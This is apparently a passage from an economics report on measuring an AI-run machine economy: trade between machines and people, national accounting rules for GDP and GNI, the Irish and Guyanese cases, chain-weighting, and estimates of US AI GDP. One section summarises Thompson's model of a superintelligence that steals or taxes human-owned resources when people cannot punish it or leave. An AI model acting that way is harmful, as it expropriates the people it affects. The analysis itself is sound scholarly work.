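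Another version has two powerful AI agents and two people, and every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents never buy from people. People can't earn back what they spend on AI products, so they stop buying from the AI agents, and the only equilibria have two separate economies.

These results hold only if what a dollar buys never changes. Suppose designs sell for $1 each, so a repair by machine costs $10. If people charge $20 for a repair, machine firms will do their own. But people who can't sell any repairs will cut their price, and at $5, a human repair costs machine firms half as much as a machine repair. Some price will suit both sides as long as people's comparative advantage is large enough to cover the cost of dealing with them.

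Price changes also undermine the doubling rule. In the model, an agent with all the money gets twice the benefit from its own products as it would with half the money. But its factories can't make any more than before, so the extra money would mostly raise prices. Cai and colleagues leave changes in the amount of money for future work.

The argument is partly right, because people who sell nothing to machine firms, and have no other income from them, can't keep buying from them. The two economies could therefore stay separate even if both would gain from trade. For trade to start, somebody has to buy first or offer credit.

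The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that each side can only trade or leave the other alone. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) adds the option of theft. In its example, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, wants zinc that people own and doesn't care about their welfare. If people can punish theft and would lose more by ignoring it than by punishing it, the ASI buys the zinc. If the ASI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival ASI's territory, it may take only part of the zinc so that they don't leave.

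If people can't leave, the ASI can either seize everything, after which they produce less, or take a share every year like a tax. Suppose it can seize 100 units now and 10 in each later year, or take 60 every year. Taking a share is better if a unit next year is worth at least 44 per cent as much to the ASI as a unit now. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what else it could do with the zinc. If it can double its resources in a year, a unit next year is worth only half a unit now, so taking a share is still slightly better. If the yearly share were 50 instead of 60, seizing everything would be better.

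In Thompson's bleakest case, the ASI can deal with people only once. People first decide whether to produce a surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. Because the ASI would steal any surplus, they produce only what they need, which leaves too little to be worth stealing. The ASI then either ignores them or pays in advance for zinc they will produce later.

Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the ASI on delivery, and ignoring people is worth 6 because the ASI can use its resources elsewhere. The ASI will pay in advance if waiting reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40 per cent. If its resources double every year, zinc delivered after a month keeps 94 per cent of its value, so the trade goes ahead. Zinc delivered after a year keeps only half, so the ASI ignores people. The longest acceptable wait is about nine months, and it shortens as the machine economy grows faster.

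When the ASI ignores people in this model, they can still live on what they produce for themselves, because the model allows theft only of zinc that people have already produced, and they can limit theft by producing less. They can't protect land, ore or sunlight this way. If the ASI wants those, withholding work gives people no leverage, and the ASI has no reason to leave them alone.

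## What GDP would record

If trade between the two economies stopped, people would see the machine economy mainly through official statistics. Those figures would depend on accounting rules as well as on what machines produced. In the two-economy example, the human economy's value added is 100 and the machine economy's is 20, but a country's recorded GDP for the same activity can be anywhere from 100 to 135.

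| Where the machine firms are and who owns them | How statisticians record them | GDP | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, resident owners | All new machines count as investment | 120 | 120 |
| At home, resident owners | Machines that firms build for themselves go unrecorded | 101 | 101 |
| Abroad, resident owners | Owners' income includes reinvested profits | 100 | 120 |
| Abroad, resident owners | Owners' income includes only dividends | 100 | 101 |
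| At home, foreign owners | Owners' income includes reinvested profits | 120 | 100 |
| At home, resident owners | 15 of the machine firms' inputs count as consumption | 135 | 135 |

The table ignores wear on the machines, which changes some of the results.

### Machines that firms build for themselves

The 60 that machine firms sell to each other adds nothing to GDP, because each sale is also another machine firm's input. A new robot does count, because its owner will use it for years. National accountants treat a product as a fixed asset if producers use it for more than a year, and otherwise as an input. This threshold could greatly affect the measured GDP of a machine economy that replaced its hardware quickly. If robots lasted ten months, statisticians would treat them as inputs, like steel, and GDP would include only the increase in firms' stocks of them.

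Statisticians can get a robot's price from the invoice when one firm buys it from another, but there is no invoice when a firm builds its own. The rules still require them to count the robot as own-account investment, though a survey that covers only sales will miss it. Suppose the machine firms build all 19 of their new machines for themselves and statisticians record none of them. They would then count sales of 62 and purchases of 61, which gives value added of 1 and a GDP of 101.

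A merger would make this mistake more likely. If all the machine firms became one company, value added would still be 20, but its only outside transactions would be sales of 2, purchases of 1 and a dividend of 1. Nearly all the evidence of what the company produced would be in its internal records.

Statisticians who knew about the new machines would still need to value them. Without a market price, they usually add up the costs of production, which are purchased inputs, wages, wear on equipment and a return on capital. The merged company pays no wages, so their estimate depends mostly on the return they assume.

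Suppose the company's equipment is worth 40 and loses 6 of that value in a year. It also buys inputs worth 1, which brings its costs to 7. Its actual output is 21, made up of 19 in new machines and 2 in sales to people, so statisticians would have to add a return of 14, or 35 per cent of the equipment's value, to get the right answer. If they assumed a more ordinary 5 per cent, they would estimate output at 9 and value added at 8. Measured GDP would be 108, and more than half of the machine economy would be missing from it.

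Statisticians also couldn't easily find the right return on capital. They normally estimate it by subtracting other costs from output, but here output is what they are trying to find. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes this problem for data that firms produce for themselves.

Wear also affects how much of the 20 is a real gain. Subtracting wear of 6 leaves a contribution of 14 to net domestic product, which is GDP minus wear. If machines wore out so fast that all 19 new ones only replaced old ones, the machine economy would still add 20 to GDP but only 1 to net domestic product. The United Nations' (2024) recommendations for its new accounting standard make net domestic product the preferred measure of growth in principle, alongside GDP. It would be a much better guide to an economy of short-lived machines, provided statisticians could estimate how long the machines last.

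### Which country the machines belong to

A country's GDP covers producers resident there. The United Nations' *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, a draft chapter of the 2025 standard, defines a producer's residence as the territory with which it has the strongest economic connection.

A company is normally resident in the country where it registers. But if it runs a production site in another country for a year or more, statisticians treat the site as a separate producer resident there. If a company registered in Ireland ran a robot factory in Chile for ten years, the factory's output would count toward Chile's GDP. Registration determines residence for companies with little or no physical presence. An AI-run firm that rented all its computing and hired other firms to do its manufacturing would be resident in the country that registered it, wherever its managers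 or customers were.

In GDP, a server can count as investment for its owner's country even when it is located elsewhere. *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter published by the International Monetary Fund, covers the main cases. Suppose a French company puts its own servers in an Icelandic firm's data centre. The servers count as French investment, and Iceland exports only the service of housing them. If the Icelandic firm owns the servers and sells the French company computing time, the servers count as Icelandic investment and France imports the computing.

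But accountants treat the French company as a server's owner, even without legal title, if it has a long-term contract for exclusive use of that particular server and bears the risks of operating it. Cloud companies also move work between data centres from moment to moment, so they may not know which country's machines did a particular job. The IMF suggests that statisticians will find it easier to track the spending.

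A factory on the Moon is harder to assign to a country. An economic territory is usually an area that one government effectively controls, and no government controls the Moon. But the draft rules require every enterprise to be resident somewhere, and they cover some similar cases. The crew of a space station belong to their home country, and a company that operates ships belongs to the country where it has its base. The most natural reading is that a Moon factory would belong to the country where its company is based or registered.

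Under this treatment, a sealed lunar factory that sent nothing home could raise its home country's GDP by 20, if statisticians could find out what it had built. An identical factory on foreign soil would add nothing to the home country's GDP, even if it shipped goods home every week.

GNI depends instead on who owns the company and how large their stake is. An investor with at least 10 per cent of the votes in a foreign company counts as a direct investor. GNI includes a direct investor's share of the company's retained profit, as if the company had paid it out and the investor had reinvested it. For smaller shareholders, GNI includes only dividends.

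Suppose the machine firms are all abroad, so GDP is 100. If one domestic company owns them, their whole profit of 20 counts as national income, and GNI is 120. If thousands of domestic savers own them through small direct shareholdings, only the dividend of 1 counts, and GNI is 101. The savers may be just as rich, because retained profits tend to raise the value of their shares, but GNI leaves out capital gains. Statisticians also subtract depreciation from a direct investor's profit, so if the machines lose 6 in value, GNI in the single-owner case is 114 rather than 120.

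### If machines counted as consumers

Under the United Nations rules for national accounts, consumption satisfies human wants or needs, and ordinary companies can't consume. The accounts therefore treat workers very differently from the robots that replace them.

Suppose a workshop makes goods worth 50, and its workers eat food worth 20, which a farm grows without buying any inputs. GDP is 70, because both the goods and the food have final buyers. Robots then replace the workers and use electricity worth 20, which a power station produces without buying any inputs. The workshop still makes goods worth 50. The electricity keeps production going, as the food did, but it is an intermediate input, so GDP doesn't count it separately and falls to 50.

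In Korinek's model, humans and machines both absorb resources, so accountants might treat them alike. Suppose they counted 15 of the 60 in inputs that machine firms buy from each other as consumption by machines. The firms' inputs from each other would fall to 45, their value added would rise from 20 to 35, and combined GDP would be 135. Machines would not have produced any more, and people would have nothing extra to buy.

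The figure of 15 is arbitrary. If accountants reclassified all 60, GDP would be 180. To choose a figure, they would need to distinguish what a machine uses for its own sake from what it uses to do its job. People's spending raises the same problem, since a worker's lunch serves both purposes, but accountants avoid it by counting everything households buy for themselves as consumption.

Treating machines like people would also cast doubt on the investment figure of 19. National accounts don't count children as a product or population growth as investment. If robots were consumers, accountants might have to count the materials that go into a new robot as consumption and stop counting the finished robot as an asset. The present rules are lopsided, but under them GDP at least has a clear meaning. It measures how much an economy produces for people to use now or for producers to use later.

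### AI and data in the 2025 standard

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts, 2025* is the sixth version of a standard first published more than seventy years ago. It keeps the basic framework of the 2008 version, so it does not redefine production or consumption for an economy run by machines. Its main changes for AI are to what counts as an asset.

The draft rules classify an AI system as a special type of software, so it counts as investment if a firm uses it for more than a year. They also encourage countries to report AI separately. But when AI is part of a robot or another machine, accountants classify the whole machine as equipment. A separate figure for AI could therefore leave out much of the AI in an automated factory, even though GDP would include it.

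Statisticians don't record investment when an AI program improves with use. The IMF draft gives the practical reason that this learning probably costs very little. Statisticians may instead assume that the program will last longer, which reduces its annual depreciation. This approach is sensible for a program that gets slightly better at spotting fraud, but it would miss much more in an economy where machines got most of their new skills by working.

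The 2025 standard makes a bigger change to the treatment of data. It counts data that a firm collects and uses for more than a year as an asset, even if the firm never sells it. Statisticians value this data at what it cost to produce. American accounts still follow the 2008 standard, which doesn't count such data as an asset (Santiago Calderón, 2026). Including it would have raised average US growth by 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024, according to experimental estimates in *Toward Economics Statistics On Own-Account Data and Databases Assets*.

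Counting data as an asset changes GDP only slightly, but it has a larger effect on explanations of growth. In *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, Santiago Calderón, Jon Samuels and Corby Garner find that this raises the contribution of computing-related assets to US growth by about a third.

The new standard also calls for countries to apply the cost method more consistently to what firms make for their own use, which the United Nations expects could noticeably change GDP. The IMF draft includes an already common case, in which a large cloud company designs its own equipment and pays another firm to manufacture it. Statisticians value the design at cost and record it as investment, either in equipment or in research and development.

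The cost method undervalues designs made by AI. Coyle and Poquiz point out that AI can produce software, designs and films at almost no extra cost, so a valuation based on cost will be close to zero. If engineers spend $1 million designing a robot for their own company, statisticians record $1 million of investment, but they record only $1,000 if an AI system produces an equally good design with $1,000 of computing. A good price index could in principle correct for this in real growth, but GDP in money terms would stay low.

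Industry statistics, which already spread AI activity across many categories, would put a steel mill without workers in the same category as mills that employ thousands. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when tables of purchases between industries, if anyone had compiled them, would have shown more steam engines and cotton but not the move from cottages to factories.

### Ireland

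In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3 per cent in 2015, while employment had grown by less than 3 per cent. Most of the jump came from a few multinational companies that had moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, which helped raise the country's capital stock by about €300 billion. Profits from these assets then counted as Irish value added, even when contractors made the goods in other countries, as long as an Irish subsidiary owned the goods.

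In the two-economy example, this would be like the machine firms moving into a country from abroad. GDP would jump from 100 to 120 without anyone making anything new.

GNI removed only part of the effect, even though foreigners owned the companies. A foreign parent's income is its profit after depreciation, so the depreciation of its Irish assets stays in Irish GNI, and patents worth billions of euros depreciate a great deal. If foreign direct investors owned the machine firms in the example and the machines lost 6 in value, profit of 14 would go abroad, leaving GNI at 106 instead of 100.

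Some companies had also moved their headquarters to Ireland while their many shareholders stayed abroad. No shareholder was large enough to count as a direct investor, so the companies' retained profits counted as Irish income. In the example, only the dividend of 1 would leave the country, so GNI would be 119 even though residents owned none of the machine firms.

In 2017, the statistics office introduced modified GNI, or GNI*, to correct for both. It subtracts the retained profits of the relocated headquarters, along with depreciation on certain intellectual property and on aircraft that Irish firms lease out. In the first figures for 2016, GDP was €275.6 billion and GNI* was €189.2 billion, 31 per cent lower.

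Ireland's multinational sector resembles a machine economy because it adds a great deal to GDP with few local workers, and most of its profit belongs to people elsewhere. It differs because much of Ireland's 2015 growth was activity that had moved from other countries, and people around the world bought the products. The statistics office could also identify the assets and companies responsible for the growth, which would be much harder with machine firms spread across every industry.

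The Irish correction would not help a country whose own residents owned the machine firms. Its GDP and GNI would both be 120, because the firms are residents and their retained profits count as national income. People would have received only the dividend of 1, so household income would be a better measure of what they received than either total.

### Guyana

Guyana began producing oil in December 2019. Its finance ministry put real GDP growth in 2024 at 43.6 per cent, a rate that would double GDP in under two years. Growth outside the oil industry was 13.1 per cent.

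A group of companies led by ExxonMobil pumps the oil from floating vessels far offshore. Foreigners own the companies, but the output counts in Guyana's GDP. Under the United Nations rules, only residents can extract a country's underground resources, so a foreign company becomes resident for statistical purposes by the time it receives a licence to extract them.

The government receives much less than the oil adds to GDP. Under the original contract, the companies can keep up to 75 per cent of the oil to recover their costs. They split the rest equally with the government, which also receives a 2 per cent royalty. While the companies' costs take up the full 75 per cent, the government gets 14.5 per cent of the oil's value. Its share rises once they have recovered more of their costs.

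Unlike Ireland's jump in 2015, Guyana's growth came from new physical production. The oil industry needs few local workers, buys its vessels from foreign shipyards and sells most of its oil abroad, so it is a good example of a fast-growing sector with weak links to the host economy. But its growth still depends on people buying fuel and on shipyards building each new vessel, since the industry can't make its own. The oil will also eventually run out.

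The 13.1 per cent growth in the rest of Guyana's economy suggests that a sector can contribute a lot to growth elsewhere in a country even if it is only loosely connected to other industries. Much of that growth came from construction and from government spending that oil revenue helped to pay for. Guyana had some bargaining power because the oil companies could not move the oilfield. A country that hosted machine firms would have the same advantage only if the firms needed something that other places couldn't supply.

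### AI investment in US GDP

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) uses investment in computers, related equipment and software as an approximation. This investment grew at annual rates of 36, 20 and 5 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. Investment in computers alone grew at an annual rate of more than 100 per cent in the first quarter.

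These figures led some commentators to say that AI accounted for nearly all American growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that equipment and software for processing information made up 92 per cent of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. But that demand includes imported equipment, which isn't part of domestic production. If an American company buys a server from Mexico for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. Statisticians subtract imports, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP.

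Many of the servers came from abroad, mainly from Mexico and Vietnam, and factories in Asia made most of the advanced chips inside them. Spending on imported computers rose even faster than investment. After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues get a much smaller contribution to annual growth, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth | From technology investment, net of imports | From consumer spending |
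|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

They describe the average contribution as around 20 per cent of growth, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15 per cent. American consumers contributed more than technology investment in every quarter, but technology investment's contribution was still large for a category of spending worth about 4 per cent of GDP.

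The estimate could be too low. Statisticians may mistake some servers for intermediate inputs and so leave them out of investment. They may also miss some of the profit that American firms earn by designing chips that foreign factories make.

Counting value added by industry gives a larger figure. Carpinelli and colleagues find that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer services added about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or around 40 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. This count includes what existing equipment produced, which the investment figures leave out, but it also includes a lot of ordinary computing, so it overstates AI's share.

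Once a data centre is running, its effect on GDP depends on who buys its services. A person's chatbot subscription is consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export. If an AI company rents computing to train a model, the spending can count as research and development, which is investment. If a car maker uses AI to run a production line, the service is an intermediate input, which adds to GDP only if the car maker produces more or frees other inputs for use elsewhere.

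Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final buyers, because few firms outside the AI industry had adopted the technology widely. They acknowledge that there is no data on the split. The share they assume may be too large, since the IMF draft describes cloud computing in general as mainly an input to other production. Training is an important exception, but it is the part of AI output least connected to human customers, and in the accounts it looks much like the 19 of new machines in the two-economy example.

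Selling computing services could become as important to GDP as building the data centers that provide them. In one calculation, a rack of advanced AI chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack. At those prices, a year's rent from a fully used rack would exceed the cost of installing and running it. This assumes customers keep paying list prices for all the available capacity. Chips also lose value quickly, so much of the income would have to pay for replacements, and net domestic product would rise by less than GDP.

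Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced that they would invest more in 2026 than in 2025. The size of the increase matters more for GDP growth than the total invested. If a company spends $100 billion on American-made equipment and buildings in one year and the same amount in the next, its investment adds $100 billion to GDP in both years but nothing to growth in the second.

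## Real growth, falling prices and the first estimates of AI GDP

Real growth excludes price changes, but prices still affect how statisticians calculate it. When part of an economy is machines that double their output every year, measured real growth depends heavily on how the price of machines changes.

### Chain-weighting

Real growth is an average of the growth rates of everything an economy produces, with each product weighted by its share of spending. Suppose that machine output in the two-economy example doubles in a year, human output grows by 3 per cent, and no prices change. The machine economy accounts for 20 of the total value added of 120, so combined growth is:

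(20/120 × 100%) + (100/120 × 3%) ≈ 19%

Under chain-weighting, statisticians update the shares every year and multiply the yearly growth factors to measure growth over longer periods. The American version, described in BEA's *Estimating Methods*, uses prices from both years being compared. If the price of machine goods halves during the year, output at the old prices rises from 120 to 143, or 19.2 per cent. At the new prices it rises from 110 to 123, or 11.8 per cent. The official formula takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 15.4 per cent.

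Before 1996, American statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. The San Francisco Fed (2002), one of the regional US central banks, illustrated the problem with this method using an imaginary economy that makes only computers and oranges. People always spend half their income on each. The number of computers grows by 10 per cent a year, the number of oranges stays the same, and computers get cheaper relative to oranges. At base-year prices, growth rises towards 10 per cent because computers come to make up almost all of measured output. Chain-weighted growth, which is calculated using prices from adjacent years, stays at 5 per cent. In the actual US figures for 1998, growth was 6.6 per cent at 1992 prices but just under 4 per cent when chain-weighted.

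Suppose machine output keeps doubling and human output keeps growing by 3 per cent for ten years. The table shows combined growth for three paths of machine prices relative to the prices of human goods.

| Machine prices each year | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Growth in year 10 | GDP after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 75% | 99% | 172 |
| Fall by half | 15% | 14% | 13% | 3.7 |
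| Fall by three quarters | 13% | 4% | 3% | 1.6 |

Machine output grows about a thousandfold in every row. If prices don't change, the machine economy soon makes up nearly all of GDP, so combined growth approaches 100 per cent. If prices halve each year, the money value of machine output stays at 20 while the human economy slowly grows, so the machine share falls from 17 to 13 per cent. If prices fall by three quarters each year, they fall faster than quantities rise, so the machine share shrinks towards zero and measured growth returns towards the human economy's 3 per cent.

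When a price falls faster than sales rise, the usual reason is that buyers have had enough of the product. That explanation fits food well but robots less well, because a firm will keep buying robots as long as they earn a good return. The last row is therefore a more plausible forecast for machine goods that people buy than for an economy of machines that build machines.

In a nearly separate machine economy, the price itself would also mean less. Machine firms in the example sell only 2 to people and buy only 1 from them, and those few trades would set the price of all the new machines relative to haircuts and houses. If trade stopped and machine firms used their own currency, statisticians would have to assume an exchange rate. Depending on the rate, they could report tenth-year growth of anything from 3 to 99 per cent.

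### New goods after full automation

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that full automation might not make GDP grow very fast, contrary to what many people expect. This could happen even if machines could make everything people make now and production of all of it accelerated, because machines would also make new products possible. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of each product, weighted by spending. If people moved most of their spending to new products whose output grew slowly, those products would dominate the average.

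An earlier version of the argument, from February 2025, uses a model with two goods. A person's satisfaction is ln(*x*₁) + *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of each good. Each extra unit of good 1 therefore adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit of good 2 adds the same amount. All growth rates below are continuous.

At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2 per cent a year, and so does GDP. When output reaches one unit, a breakthrough fully automates production of good 1 and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same to make, so their prices are equal. When people have one unit of good 1, a little more of either good would satisfy them equally. From then on, they spend all their extra income on good 2.

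Productivity in both industries now grows by 30 per cent a year for 14 years. People still buy one unit of good 1, but their purchases of good 2 rise from nothing to about 66 units. GDP grows by 30 per cent a year.

After that, productivity in making good 1 grows even faster, at 100 per cent a year, but productivity in making good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, an extra unit becomes half as valuable and its price halves, so people keep spending the same 1/67 of their budget on it. GDP growth is therefore 100/67, or about 1.5 per cent a year.

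| Stage | Output of good 1 | Output of good 2 | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | Grows 2% a year | Not yet invented | 2% |
| Next 14 years | Stays at 1 unit | Rises from 0 to 66 units | 30% |
| Afterwards | Grows 100% a year | Stays at 66 units | 1.5% |

Growth ends up lower than before automation, although people are far better off. Without good 2, growth would have risen from 2 per cent to 30 and then to 100.

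This resembles cost disease, in which the activity with the slowest productivity growth comes to dominate spending. But cost disease usually involves work that only people can do, and nothing in this example needs a human worker. The example also rests on a weak assumption, that productivity in making good 2 stops growing. If machines can make everything, they can presumably get faster at making good 2 as well, and growth would then pick up again. For growth to stay low, even newer products would have to keep taking over people's spending.

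Trammell gives an example with an endless series of products, each of which eventually becomes so easy to make that people can have unlimited amounts of it for free. By then they are spending their money on products that are still scarce. GDP grows at the same rate every year, even though output of one product after another explodes. Books are a rough real-world case. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

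A steady supply of new products might explain why growth has been so stable in the past. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) models an economy that introduces the same number of new goods in each period, where GDP growth depends on how the prices and quantities of those goods change afterwards. For example, if one new product at a time accounts for a tenth of all spending and its output grows by 30 per cent a year until the next one replaces it, GDP grows by 3 per cent a year indefinitely, even if nothing else grows.

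GDP can also depend on the order of events. In another of Trammell's examples, food output grows by 5 per cent a year, and then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 per cent. People spend a growing share of their income on the quartets, so GDP growth sinks towards 1 per cent. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same amount of food as if quartets had never been invented, but measured GDP is lower.

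These problems would not arise if people divided their budgets in the same proportions however rich they were, but billionaires spend a much smaller share of their income on basic food than poor people do. Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are richer today, and to whether a country is richer than it was a century ago. He doubts that it is a good guide to which of two possible futures would be better.

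Trammell's estimates imply about a one in two chance that measured GDP growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, or roughly 30 per cent a year. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before its growth has risen more than tenfold. In the other two thirds of cases, he thinks there is a one in four chance that growth peaks at or below ten times today's rate, which brings the total to 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3), or one half. He thinks growth could also be slower than today, but gives no separate probability.

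In the other half of the distribution, growth is extremely high. If machines can do everything, Trammell's central case is growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's, because an octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year and robots might do better. This comparison has the same weakness as Shulman's with chickens, since robots need chip factories and animals don't. The February 2025 version also didn't consider new goods a very strong reason to expect slow growth. The argument is best taken as a warning that GDP growth of a few per cent wouldn't rule out a huge acceleration in production.

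It also applies mainly to what people buy. Trammell defines real GDP as what people could consume if nobody saved, but nearly all the machine economy's output in this scenario is investment. Official statisticians would count new machines directly, at machine prices. A new kind of entertainment for people would therefore do little to hide a machine economy that reinvested 95 per cent of its output, while a collapse in the price of machines would do much more.

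### Machine prices and human prices

The goods that machines use get cheaper faster than the goods that people use. Korinek explains that this is because machines' goods take less human labour to produce than things like childcare and restaurant meals.

Suppose that in one year total income rises from $100 to $105, the things people buy become 2 per cent more expensive, and the things machines use become 30 per cent cheaper. Real income has grown by 2.9 per cent if we adjust for the prices of the things people buy (105/1.02 = 102.9), but by 50 per cent if we adjust for the prices of the things machines use (105/0.7 = 150).

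The same applies to interest rates. Someone who lends $100 at 6 per cent gets back $106. The real return is 3.9 per cent for a lender who wants to buy groceries, but 51 per cent for a firm that wants to buy robots, because robots have become so much cheaper in the meantime. A separate machine economy could therefore have very high real interest rates, measured in its own prices, without anyone paying a high rate in dollars.

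Machine prices are better for estimating how many more machines an economy could build and run, while human prices are better for estimating what people's dividends from machine firms will buy. If a pension fund's shares rose by 5 per cent while falling robot prices let it buy 50 per cent more robots, its members would not be 50 per cent richer.

Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports an early estimate by Korinek that the economy of artificially intelligent agents had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human economy had almost stagnated. The article doesn't explain the calculation. It treats technology firms such as Google and Facebook as the clearest examples of such agents at the time. People ran these firms and were the audience for their advertising, so the estimate shows that a fast-growing sector existed, but not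 that it was separate from the human economy.

### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2023 to 2025 are much more detailed. They imagine an island that contains every American data centre and AI research lab but no people, so it imports labour as well as electricity, and it exports AI services. AI tools used to develop other AI stay on the island, as does the training of new models, which counts as investment in "model capital". AI GDP is the island's final output minus its imports.

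Few of the necessary figures come directly from company accounts, so Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They use the mix of chips and the power each type draws to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. They estimate that US spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster, from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 10.7 million. A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales is broadly similar once they allow for its wider coverage.

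They assume that half the computing goes to training and other research, and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. They also assume that AI companies sell inference for 1.5 times what the computing costs, and that the people who build and run these services cost 10 per cent as much as the computing.

| US AI GDP, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
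| AI services revenue | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| AI services labour | −1.9 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **41.9** | **102.5** | **250.7** |

AI GDP in money terms was about $250 billion in 2025, close to the annual revenue of US passenger airlines and less than 1 per cent of US GDP. It had grown by about 145 per cent in each of the previous two years.

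Chips don't appear in the table because they add as much to imports as to investment, like the imported servers in US GDP. Their absence makes AI GDP look more self-sufficient than it is. AI GDP is also a gross measure, and a net figure would be considerably lower.

To estimate real growth, Korinek and McKelvey measure how fast AI services of a given ability became cheaper. They use prices from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches each level of performance on standard tests. These prices fell by about 97 per cent a year. But newer models also write longer answers, with length growing about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of completing a task fell by about 94 per cent a year, or 16-fold. Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold a year, so its real output rose about 39-fold a year.

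The estimate for training is based on research showing that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls by roughly two thirds each year. Combined with the growth in computing capacity, this makes real training output grow almost ninefold a year.

Real AI GDP, calculated with the same kind of chain-weighting that BEA uses, grew by an estimated 2,600 per cent in 2024 and 2,658 per cent in 2025. It grew faster than AI output because the island's imports of power and labour grew much more slowly than its output.

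At 2023 prices, this takes AI GDP from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025. Comparing that figure with real US GDP is meaningless, even though the two are roughly the same size. As the San Francisco Fed points out, chain-weighted components don't add up to real GDP, and the ratio of a component to the total can even exceed one. Only a ratio of values at current prices is a true share, and for AI that is still below 1 per cent. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) found that mistakes of this kind had become very common among economists within a few years of the American switch to chain-weighting.

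Korinek and McKelvey also calculate how much US growth the official figures could have missed. If all the improvement in AI services had passed straight into final output, real GDP would have grown by an extra 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these numbers as an upper bound and don't claim that the actual error is large, because nobody knows how much more firms produce when the AI they use gets better.

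### How far to trust the estimate

The spending figure is much more reliable than the real growth figure, which relies on test scores. A model that solves harder mathematics problems is no more useful to someone who wants a polite email. The economist Timothy Taylor argued on the blog Conversable Economist that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond a certain level. Official statisticians already adjust for quality in products such as computers, but a 20-fold rise in adjusted output doesn't mean that users get 20 times as much value.

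Suppose some improvements were of no use to users, so that the 16-fold annual fall in price benefited them only as much as a fully useful fourfold fall would have. Real inference output would then have grown about tenfold a year instead of 39-fold. That is still very fast, so Korinek and McKelvey are probably right that part of the AI sector is growing far faster than official statistics suggest. But the exact figure of 2,600 per cent deserves little confidence.

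The price index may also overstate the gains because it follows the cheapest model at each level, while many users pay for a more powerful model than they need. The method combines spending estimated from computing costs with prices that customers pay, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stay about the same. But measuring output from computing does include free chatbots, which standard revenue figures miss.

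The assumption that computing is split evenly between training and inference has little effect on total AI GDP. The 2025 figure would be $233 billion if 30 per cent of computing went to inference, and $268 billion if 70 per cent did. The split matters more for real growth, because inference improved faster than training. Real AI output would have grown by roughly 1,700 per cent in 2025 with inference's share held constant at 30 per cent, and by roughly 2,900 per cent with it held at 70 per cent, compared with the published 2,271 per cent.

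The split matters most for judging how separate the machine economy is from the human one. If half of computing goes to inference, the island exports AI services worth 66 per cent of its GDP. That figure falls to 42 per cent if inference takes 30 per cent of computing, and rises to 86 per cent if it takes 70. These estimates are slightly too high, since AI labs use some of the services themselves. Korinek and McKelvey also assume the same split in every year, so their accounts couldn't show whether the AI sector was using more of its computing to improve itself and less to serve people.

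### Signs of a growing split

Even with these doubts, the AI activity these figures measure is far from being a separate economy. The table compares the figures with the machine firms in the two-economy example.

| Share of value added, unless stated | AI sector, 2025 | Two-economy example | Change that would suggest a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to the human economy | 66% | 10% | Fall |
| Labour, power and other inputs from the human economy | 9% | 5% | Fall |
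| Output invested within the sector | 44% | 95% | Rise |
| Share of new equipment that machine firms make | None | All | Rise |

Equipment is the clearest difference, since people still run the chip industry and build the data centres. If the human economy stopped supplying chips, the AI sector could keep running for a while but couldn't expand. The low figure for other inputs is weak evidence of independence, because a data centre produces nothing without electricity.

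Falling prices are another sign that the AI sector is still connected to the human economy. Korinek and McKelvey describe the sector's terms of trade as rapidly worsening, because it sells far more each year at far lower prices. Its customers gain from this, which is how trade is supposed to spread growth from one economy to another. If the AI sector sold nothing to people, it could become just as productive without making anything cheaper for them.

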